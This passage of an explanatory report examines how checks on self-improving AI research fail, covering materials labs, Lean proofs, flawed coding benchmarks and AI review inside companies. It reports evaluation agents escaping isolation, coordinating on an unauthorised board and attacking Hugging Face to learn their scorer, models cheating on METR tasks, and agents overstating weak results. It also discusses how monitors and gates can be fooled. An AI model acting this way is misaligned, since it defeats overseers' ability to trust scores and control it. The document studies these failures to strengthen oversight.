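The formula requires 25%. The sample had the right ingredients in the right proportions, but not the arrangement that would have made it new.

For another compound, MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main difference between the ordered and disordered versions is a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10 degrees. Better software couldn't have settled which version it was, because the two look almost the same in the range the lab measured.

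Leeman and colleagues worked from data they reconstructed from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. A lack of evidence for order also doesn't prove that a sample was disordered. But their criticism holds without such proof, because anyone who claims to have made a new material has to show that it explains the measurements better than known materials do.

#### The reply and the correction

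Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, had answered Palgrave's first criticisms online in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided more data to support the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do.

In January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had assessed the result. They removed one compound that was in the software's training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 full successes that Leeman and colleagues examined.

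The two analyses still seem to reach very different conclusions, partly because they use different definitions. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues regard these as different materials. The analyses also differ on the quality of the fits, which a shared definition wouldn't resolve. Someone who wants to know which combinations of elements form a stable powder could reasonably use the corrected count, but it doesn't support the original claim of 41 new materials.

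The A-Lab's interpretation of its measurements was not independent of its predictions, because the predictions and the reference patterns were both based on the assumption that the crystal structures were ordered. Similarly, the Breakout agent's program and tests both rely on the assumption of instant response. But the A-Lab's measurements were still independent, so other chemists could use them to test rival explanations.

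A misreading could also have affected later experiments. The A-Lab kept a record of 88 reactions it had identified and used them to skip recipes whose results it could infer, which can shrink the search by up to 80%. If one of those identifications was wrong, the system could rule out a recipe that would have worked and never run the experiment that would reveal the mistake.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

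A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have to interpret measurements, but the formal statement it receives may not express what people meant.

Lean's standard library defines division by zero to give 0, so that division always has a result. No number x satisfies 1/x = 0, but a word-for-word translation of that claim into Lean is false, because x = 0 satisfies the equation there. Lean would accept a disproof of the translated claim, and every step would be correct. A careless translation can also include assumptions that contradict each other, such as x > 5 and x < 3. Lean will then accept a proof of any conclusion about x, because no such x exists. If a self-modifying system earns a reward for every accepted proof, training will reinforce proofs that depend on these translation errors along with proofs of the intended claims.

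The risk is greater when the system that finds the proof also writes the formal statement. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August 2026, a pre-release version of its Astra model produced the arguments, and people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. The model then wrote the Lean version of each argument. Lean is independent of the model, but if the model misinterpreted a problem, the same error could appear in both the manuscript and the Lean statement, and Lean would not detect it.

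An outside reader can catch such a mistake by comparing the formal statement with the original problem, which is usually much quicker than following the whole proof. People need to compare the proofs as well, as a recent example shows. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours.

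Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the Lean check doesn't verify the written proof, which is the one mathematicians are trying to understand.

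#### What Lean checked in the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the rest might contain errors.

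The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. If the step with the wrong sign had been part of a formal proof, Lean would have rejected it.

Accounts differ on who found the errors. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. An internal audit would have been more useful before publication than a day after it, when the serious errors were found. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios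 matemáticos* (2026).

Independent review has so far covered only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some unformalised proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release hasn't endorsed the findings.

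Some of the manuscripts are also hard to review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, about the collection, and its response described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". That is a reason to check the result, but a second model's judgment from only reading a proof is weak evidence for or against it.

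A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new, important or properly credited. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. As with the A-Lab, a result could be valid but less new than announced.

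Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. That wouldn't weaken the proofs, but it would make the number of solved problems a poor measure of ability, since a system could raise the number by choosing easier questions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge its success rate.

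### Programming tests that reject correct programs

A benchmark combines a specification with a way to measure whether a program meets it. SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine used for selection, consists of 500 tasks from real software projects. In each task, the system reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. Automated tests then check whether the change works.

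In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of these tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The research organisation Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

A test can reject a correct program, as in this invented example. Suppose the task is to add a search option that ignores capitalization. The test turns the option on by the name `ignore_case`, which the project's programmers chose but the task description doesn't mention. A program that works correctly but calls the option `case_insensitive` fails. A model that has memorized the published solution will use the expected name and pass.

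The audit's percentage implies that about 82 of the 138 tasks are flawed, which is 16% of the full benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A higher score would then suggest that the system had remembered or guessed details that the task didn't give. Some correct solutions will match the tests by luck, so 84% isn't a strict limit.

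The main danger for a gate is that flawed tasks can change which candidate wins. Suppose 84 of 100 tasks are sound and the other 16 require an unstated detail.

| Version | Sound tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Candidate that programs better | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Candidate that remembers more published solutions | 60 | 8 | 68 |

The gate picks the candidate with the better memory, which is no better than the incumbent at new programming work.

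This doesn't invalidate the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. Its score on a subset of the benchmark rose by 30 points, more than the known flaws could explain if the subset had a typical share of them. The language model's weights also stayed fixed, so it couldn't have memorised more solutions between versions, although new agent code might have made better use of what it had already memorised. A system that retrains its own weights on public code would be at much greater risk of memorising solutions.

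The audit probably also missed tests that are too lenient. These are worse for a gate because they let bad changes through, while the main harm of overly strict tests is that they reject good ones. The audit covered tasks that models often failed, which is a good way to find strict tests. But when a lenient test accepts a wrong program, the task looks like a success and is less likely to attract attention. To find lenient tests, someone would have to examine the passes as closely as the failures.

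Switching benchmarks may not solve the problem. In a second audit in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken. Nobody has independently checked that estimate, and OpenAI's own models compete on such benchmarks. If the estimate is roughly right, a lead of a few points on SWE-bench Pro could come entirely from the broken tasks. To guard against this, a gate could recalculate each comparison without the disputed tasks and check whether the same candidate still wins.

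### Agents that attacked a company to learn about their scorer

A well-designed test can still fail if the system gains access to the part that is supposed to be sealed. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

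OpenAI published its account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning the same day. About 1,200 agents took part in the evaluation, and each was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

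METR judged that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. This is an inference about the purpose of many agents' actions, so it is less certain than the record of what they did. Either aim could undermine validation, because stolen answers let an agent pass particular tasks without solving them, and knowledge of the scorer could let it concentrate on whatever earns points, even on tasks it has never seen.

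Limiting submissions, as in Anthropic's research on weak supervision, does not stop an agent from escaping the evaluation and looking for information elsewhere.

Hacking evaluations have a particular weakness, because the ability they measure is also the ability an agent needs to break out of the test environment. The test therefore becomes less trustworthy as candidates improve. Even if the environment contained the incumbent, that is only limited evidence that it will contain the next candidate. The gate's owner has to check that the isolation held before reading the score, and discard the score if it didn't.

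Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. A gate that used these scores to accept changes automatically could have installed several new versions before anyone knew the scores were unsound.

### Why one remedy doesn't cover all of these failures

In every case, part of the validation channel stayed sound while another part failed.

| Test | What worked | What failed | How people found the problem |
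|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | The X-ray measurements | Targets and reference patterns shared the same assumption | Other chemists reanalysed the published patterns |
| AI-written proofs | Lean's check of each step | The formal proof may differ from the stated problem or the written argument | Mathematicians compared the Lean code with the paper |
| SWE-bench Verified | The tests ran the same way for every program | Some tests rejected correct programs | Auditors examined tasks that models often failed |
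| Hacking evaluation | Records of the agents' actions survived | The agents got past their isolation | The victim disclosed the attack, and investigators studied the records |

A tighter seal would help with the hacking evaluation, but it wouldn't change the assumptions about crystals built into the A-Lab's software or the option name required by a programming test. It could even make such faults harder to find, since the chemists needed the A-Lab's published patterns and Hansen's team needed the Lean code. Somebody other than the proposer therefore needs to inspect a sealed test, because the secrecy that excludes the proposer also excludes most people who might notice a mistake.

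Tests written by independent people can also be wrong. The programmers who wrote the SWE-bench tests had no connection with the models under test, but their tests still rejected correct programs. Independence makes the test and the candidate less likely to share a mistake, but somebody also has to check the test against programs whose quality is already known. A good test should accept several correct solutions written in different ways and reject several plausible wrong ones.

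### What these cases can show about frequency

These cases show that outside tests can fail in serious projects, and how those failures arise. They can't show how often outside tests fail, since the cases came to attention because something went wrong. The percentages within them also need careful interpretation.

The 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified comes from tasks that models often failed, where faulty tests are probably more common. Without information about the other 362 tasks, the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark could be anything from 16%, if all the others are sound, to 89%, if none are. A random sample would give a much better estimate. If auditors examined 100 randomly chosen tasks and found 20 flawed, the true share would probably lie between about 12% and 28%.

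The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but that figure counts only errors serious enough for withdrawal and found by the next day. The figure will probably rise as mathematicians read more of the collection. Buzzard's sample isn't representative either, since he chose manuscripts from his own field.

The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack were 58% of the total, but they shared a message board, so one agent's discovery could influence hundreds of others. The incident is therefore statistically closer to one observation than to 700, and 58% can't be read as the chance that a single agent would attack a company.

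The count also depends on what researchers release. Outsiders could criticise the A-Lab and the 722 manuscripts because the researchers had released their patterns and proofs. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI also says its model has proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another famous question in mathematical physics, but is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviews it. Nobody outside that process can check the proof yet, so the lack of reported errors is almost no evidence that it is correct.

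## Company records of how far checking has moved away from people

AI companies do most of their development in private, so they are the main source of evidence on how much of it AI does. At the companies that publish figures, AI first took over much of the work of proposing changes and has since taken on much of the checking.

### How much AI proposes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of code, so a thousand routine lines weigh more than ten lines that change how a model learns. It also doesn't show who decided the code was worth writing.

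A later measure covers research as well as code. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the rating scale, which Epoch AI devised. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, it needs no human involvement. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, and none had reached level 5.

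The Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of contribution.

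Anthropic's own models therefore produced the rating, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they rate Claude's contribution too high or too low. A steady bias wouldn't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. But if many tasks were just below the line between levels 3 and 4 in February, a modest change in working habits could have raised the figure a lot. People could check the rating by classifying a random sample of the same tasks. If they agreed on what "leads" means, a sample of 400 would give the share to within about four percentage points.

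OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses different measures. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But over the previous six months, a person had corrected or redirected the agent at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

That figure leaves out the failed tasks, and an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) also points out that the count of interventions doesn't separate a researcher who understood the code and found a flaw from one who saw a bad result and told the agent to try again.

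The two companies' figures can't be combined or compared, because one company's cover kinds of task and the other's cover working time and success. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting by the leading companies of how much of their research is done by AI, or of how much model improvement comes from AI's own ideas.

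### How much AI checks

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase before it can merge. The company ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

These bugs had already got past the checks in use at the time, so the result shows that the AI reviewer can catch bugs those checks miss. Showing that it could replace them would also require a count of the bugs that people caught and Claude would have missed. Anthropic's engineers wrote the code behind those incidents. Now that Claude writes most of the code, the author and reviewer are more likely to make the same mistakes, so the reviewer may catch a smaller proportion of the bugs.

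AI also monitors the agents' actions. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that a monitor examines every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

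A low block rate could mean that agents rarely attempt harmful actions or that the monitors rarely catch them. To tell these apart, someone would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors stop. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, so they don't test whether a change makes the next model better.

Even the companies' records of AI's performance depend on AI judges.

| What the company reports | What made the judgement |
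|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | A separate Claude model |
| Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions in May | A Claude judge |
| Claude chose a better next research step than a person in 64% of selected cases | A Claude model that knew how the session ended |
| OpenAI's agents succeeded more often on researchers' tasks from January to July | An AI classifier, for tasks with a known outcome |

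Anthropic's study of its own workplace, published in October, found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% in autumn 2025. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". This is evidence that people still matter to the work, but it also gives the company a reason to let agents proceed without them.

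### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed record of what happens to review comes from outside the AI laboratories. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that needs someone's approval. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

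| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. He and colleagues attribute only part of this to AI, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

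The merge rate hardly moved, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The steady merge rate doesn't show that quality held up, because the review process had also changed. If reviewers become more lenient, worse changes can merge at the same rate.

Reversals are somewhat better evidence because they come after the merge, but they count only the faults that somebody notices and chooses to fix by undoing the change. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty at first, and the company notices and reverses half of them. Later the company makes twice as many changes and 4% are faulty, but people read less of the code and reverse only a quarter of the faulty ones. The reversal rate is 1% both times, but undetected faults have risen from 1% to 3% of changes, and their number has risen sixfold.

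Programmers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. He and his colleagues looked for such repairs and found no clear increase. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature. But they couldn't see which files each fix changed. None of these measures detects security holes or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

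He and colleagues therefore claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly, which seems right. There is some evidence that people took AI-written changes seriously. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on them than on comparable changes by the same developer, and took about 20% longer to approve them.

Results from public projects are less consistent. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project merged almost nothing without review, whether people or agents had written it. The second study calculates a rate for each project first, so a few busy projects can't dominate its result, which may explain part of the difference. Projects that did skip review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. Changes to tests can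 be the most dangerous kind for a self-modifying system, though people presumably consider them low-risk.

### What outsiders found

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, then graded them as they would a conference submission.

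Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. They also left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

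Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own preferred answer to the question. Still, both rejections were clear. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they had already raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the checking worked better than the research, although a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

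METR's June 2026 measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on a single human decision. METR estimates how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. Its estimates for this model were 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending only on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest estimate counts those runs as failures, and the highest counts them as successes.

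An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such a spread. On tasks of a certain length, a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. METR looks for the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so these tasks are too long for the model under the first rule but not under the other two.

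METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the two larger numbers mainly reflect how often the model cheated on long tasks. A gate that counted cheating as success could accept a candidate only because it cheated more than the incumbent.

Later results point in the same direction. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though those two models lead its index of benchmark scores.

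### Work that only people can test so far

Sarma and colleagues found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what its researchers' agents write is high-level planning. Anthropic likewise says that choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends are human strengths for now.

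Chen and colleagues divide this bottleneck into checking results and choosing what deserves evaluation. Better verifiers can take over the checking from people, but they don't help with the choice. A company with enough computing power for only one large training run never learns what the run it turned down would have produced. Even the result of the run it chose may take months to arrive and depend on many other decisions.

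Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement on a small scale. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A judge that could see how the session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion in 64% of cases. But Anthropic had picked moments where the person did badly, and on 127 others where the person's choice was good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test covers single steps within a project that people had already chosen, which is a narrower task than deciding what a laboratory should study next year.

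The companies expect this work to move away from people. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's models, and that full automation would come by 2027 at the latest (Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, however, has argued for systems with limited autonomy.

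### The case for keeping people in the channel

Claude now writes the code, reviews it, monitors the agents and rates their success, so a mistake common to Claude models could pass every stage. People are more likely to catch such a mistake than Claude is. They can also notice when a test measures the wrong thing, as human researchers did when they rejected papers that used unsuitable data to answer the question.

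A person's signature achieves none of this if the person doesn't understand the change. Anthropic's definition of "leads" includes human approval, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that it doesn't require understanding. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. They also cite a randomised experiment in which using AI made developers worse at understanding and debugging an unfamiliar programming library. In their own analysis of leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as output grew.

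Their remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis:

1. Independent auditors follow the development work and choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method.
2. The people responsible for it explain it without help from AI. Between them they must know its design and behaviour thoroughly and be familiar with its results, but they needn't explain why a neural network behaves as it does.
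3. If they fail, work on the contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it.
4. Repeated failures cost the team its authority to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.

A small random audit can expose a widespread problem. If nobody understands 10% of a company's contributions, 20 audits chosen at random have an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. The same 20 audits would almost certainly miss a single dangerous change among thousands. A change that people understand can still be a bad one, so an audit can't replace a test of performance. Bodkin and colleagues don't yet have results from a company that has used their proposal.

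Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would give outsiders a continuous view by verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and monitoring figures such as the 26%.

A METR study of Anthropic is an example of what such access can achieve. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and saw results from unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from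 the published report, and METR acknowledged that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The public therefore has an outside assessment, which is better than the company's word alone, but can't check it.

A third idea is to require a safety case before a training run continues. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waiting until release is too late if agents already do research inside the company, as the Hugging Face attack showed. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI still sets that standard and decides whether its models have met it. Bodkin and colleagues note that researchers have outlined a safety case for deploying a model that might be working against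 its developers, but nobody has demonstrated one.

Stopping one model may also shift the work to others. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Greater use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. A rule that covers only the most advanced model would therefore leave most of the research running.

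### The case for better tests instead of more reviewers

The opposing argument is that human review is already too slow and often not very good. Anthropic describes it as a new bottleneck. At the company He and colleagues studied, the doubled review load mostly produced silent approvals, and there is little reason to think more of these would catch many faults.

Careful human review is also less reliable than people tend to assume. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A review process this inconsistent would reject many good changes to an AI system and accept many poor ones.

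A machine-checkable test gives the same result every time and can be run on every change. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback by strength, from formal verifiers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and report that self-improvement has been most successful where the feedback is strongest. On this view, an engineer does more for safety by spending a month writing a good test for a whole class of faults than by spending it reading changes. Claude caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents, which suggests that AI reviewers can help where no exact test exists.

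This argument is convincing for properties that a test can check, such as whether a program still gives correct outputs. It is much weaker for choosing a research direction or deciding what counts as cheating, where people disagree because there is no agreed test. AI-assisted review also brings back the problem of shared errors. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), a study of public projects, found that bot-written changes reviewed by GitHub's Copilot merged at a rate 21.5% lower than those it hadn't reviewed, while human-written changes it reviewed merged slightly faster. If the lower rate reflects quality, as the study suggests, these projects needed something besides AI review to keep poor changes out.

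Much of the disagreement is about where to use limited human attention. Suppose a company produces 1,000 changes a week, 20 of them faulty, and its staff can read 100 properly. If they choose at random, they will see about two faulty changes. If an AI reviewer picks out 100 suspicious changes that include 15 of the faulty ones, they can catch at most 15.

But the other five never reach a person, so the company has no way of knowing they exist. It could have people read 80 of the suspicious changes and 20 chosen at random from the rest. That would lower the number of faults caught each week to about 12, and the random sample would reveal a missed fault only about once every nine weeks. Over a year, though, those five or six faults would give the company an independent estimate of how much its AI reviewer misses.

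## How the tests themselves can be revised

A fixed test can stop being useful. Once an agent's programs return every ball in its Breakout test, the test can't show whether the next program is better. A fixed score also allows drift in anything it doesn't measure. The rules of chess can stay fixed because they define the whole task. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system expected to move into new fields, find new goals and rebuild its own machinery has no fixed score that covers its whole task, so its evaluator may have to improve as well. But a system that can rewrite its test can also make the test easier, and its rising score will then look like progress.

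Zenil and colleagues therefore allow evaluators, instruments and formal specifications to change, provided that each revision faces constraints the system isn't rewriting at the same time. Besides plain cheating, this condition covers cases where a system could pass every test it had set itself because it chose experiments that can't count against the theory it favours, or wrote a specification that omits the property people care about.

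### The evaluative lock

*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) explains why a constraint of this kind is unavoidable. It distinguishes the rules a system follows, the mechanisms that change those rules, and the criteria for keeping a change. In the Breakout example, these are policy.py, the language model that edits it, and tests.py.

Changing a criterion leads to a problem Koch calls the "evaluative lock". If the old criterion approves the new one, the old criterion still governs the change. If something else approves it, the designers need to say what that is and how it relates to the old criterion. Koch considers other ways to change a criterion, such as environmental pressure or a trial on a copy of the system, and argues that each still relies on some stable context for judging the result.

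Suppose the Breakout test contains only straight balls, and somebody proposes adding bounces. The old test can't show that the change is an improvement, because a program that handles bounces scores no better on it than one that doesn't. The reason to add bounces is that balls bounce in real games, which are the stable context here whether or not anybody has written that down.

The context for a decision has to stay stable only while it is in use, and Koch allows that it may be revised later. Designers therefore don't need a permanent test, but they do need to avoid changing a test and the evidence for that change at the same time.

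Adding bounces changes how the test measures an existing aim, playing Breakout well, whereas deciding that the program should play entertainingly would change the aim itself. Real games can show whether a test predicts good play, but no measurement can show that people ought to want entertaining play, so people have to authorise that kind of change. Koch offers a conceptual argument without experiments, and finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own evaluation criterion.

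### Searching better and accepting more

A system that starts to pass more tests may have become better at finding acceptable solutions, or the verifier may have begun to accept solutions it would previously have rejected. Lu separates these two effects. Under a fixed verifier, better search finds acceptable solutions sooner but doesn't change which tasks have one.

Lu demonstrates this with an agent that repairs very small programs. Each program takes four or eight true-or-false inputs and combines them in pairs until one output remains. Each step applies AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true). The agent must choose operators that give the right output for every possible set of inputs. A verifier checks every set and, if the program fails on any, returns one of them.

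One version of the agent tries programs in a set order. The other uses the same order but remembers the cases that earlier programs failed and skips any program that would fail one of them. Lu ran both versions on every solvable target in 16 orders, for 36,864 paired runs. The table shows the results for eight inputs.

| Operators the agent may change | Solvable targets | Average verifier calls without feedback | Average verifier calls with feedback |
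|---|---|---|---|
| The four that combine the original inputs | 81 | 41 | 5.6 |
| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.4 |

Feedback cut the number of verifier calls by up to 99%, but the agent eventually solved the same targets with or without it. Skipping programs that fail on a remembered case never loses a correct one, because a correct program can't fail on those cases. The agent still has to check each skipped program against its list of failures, so feedback reduces computing time much less than it reduces verifier calls.

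Changing the permissions did make more targets reachable, including some that no search could have reached before. Suppose a program with four inputs should output true if inputs 1 and 2 are both true, or if inputs 3 and 4 are both true. Under the stricter permissions, the final operator is always AND. When the first two inputs are true and the last two are false, the output should be true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false for two false inputs, so the second half of every permitted program gives false, and so does the final AND. Allowing the agent to change the final operator to OR lets it build a program that computes the target.

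The new permissions are an improvement because the verifier checked programs against the same table of correct outputs before and after the change. A gate that accepted every program would also accept more programs, but the extra ones would be wrong. Lu's experiment is small and symbolic, with no language model, and the system didn't choose its own permissions. The wider permissions also made search harder, so an agent with a tight limit on verifier calls could solve fewer of the original targets.

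### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, built a system in which agents and their evaluators improve together. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system keeps an archive of earlier versions. Each version contains agents that do a task, agents that evaluate the results, and an agent that edits the code of both. The search works as follows:

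1. The system freezes one evaluator, which scores all the task agents for a period called an epoch.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best cautious estimate of its anchor score takes over. In a tie, the current evaluator stays.
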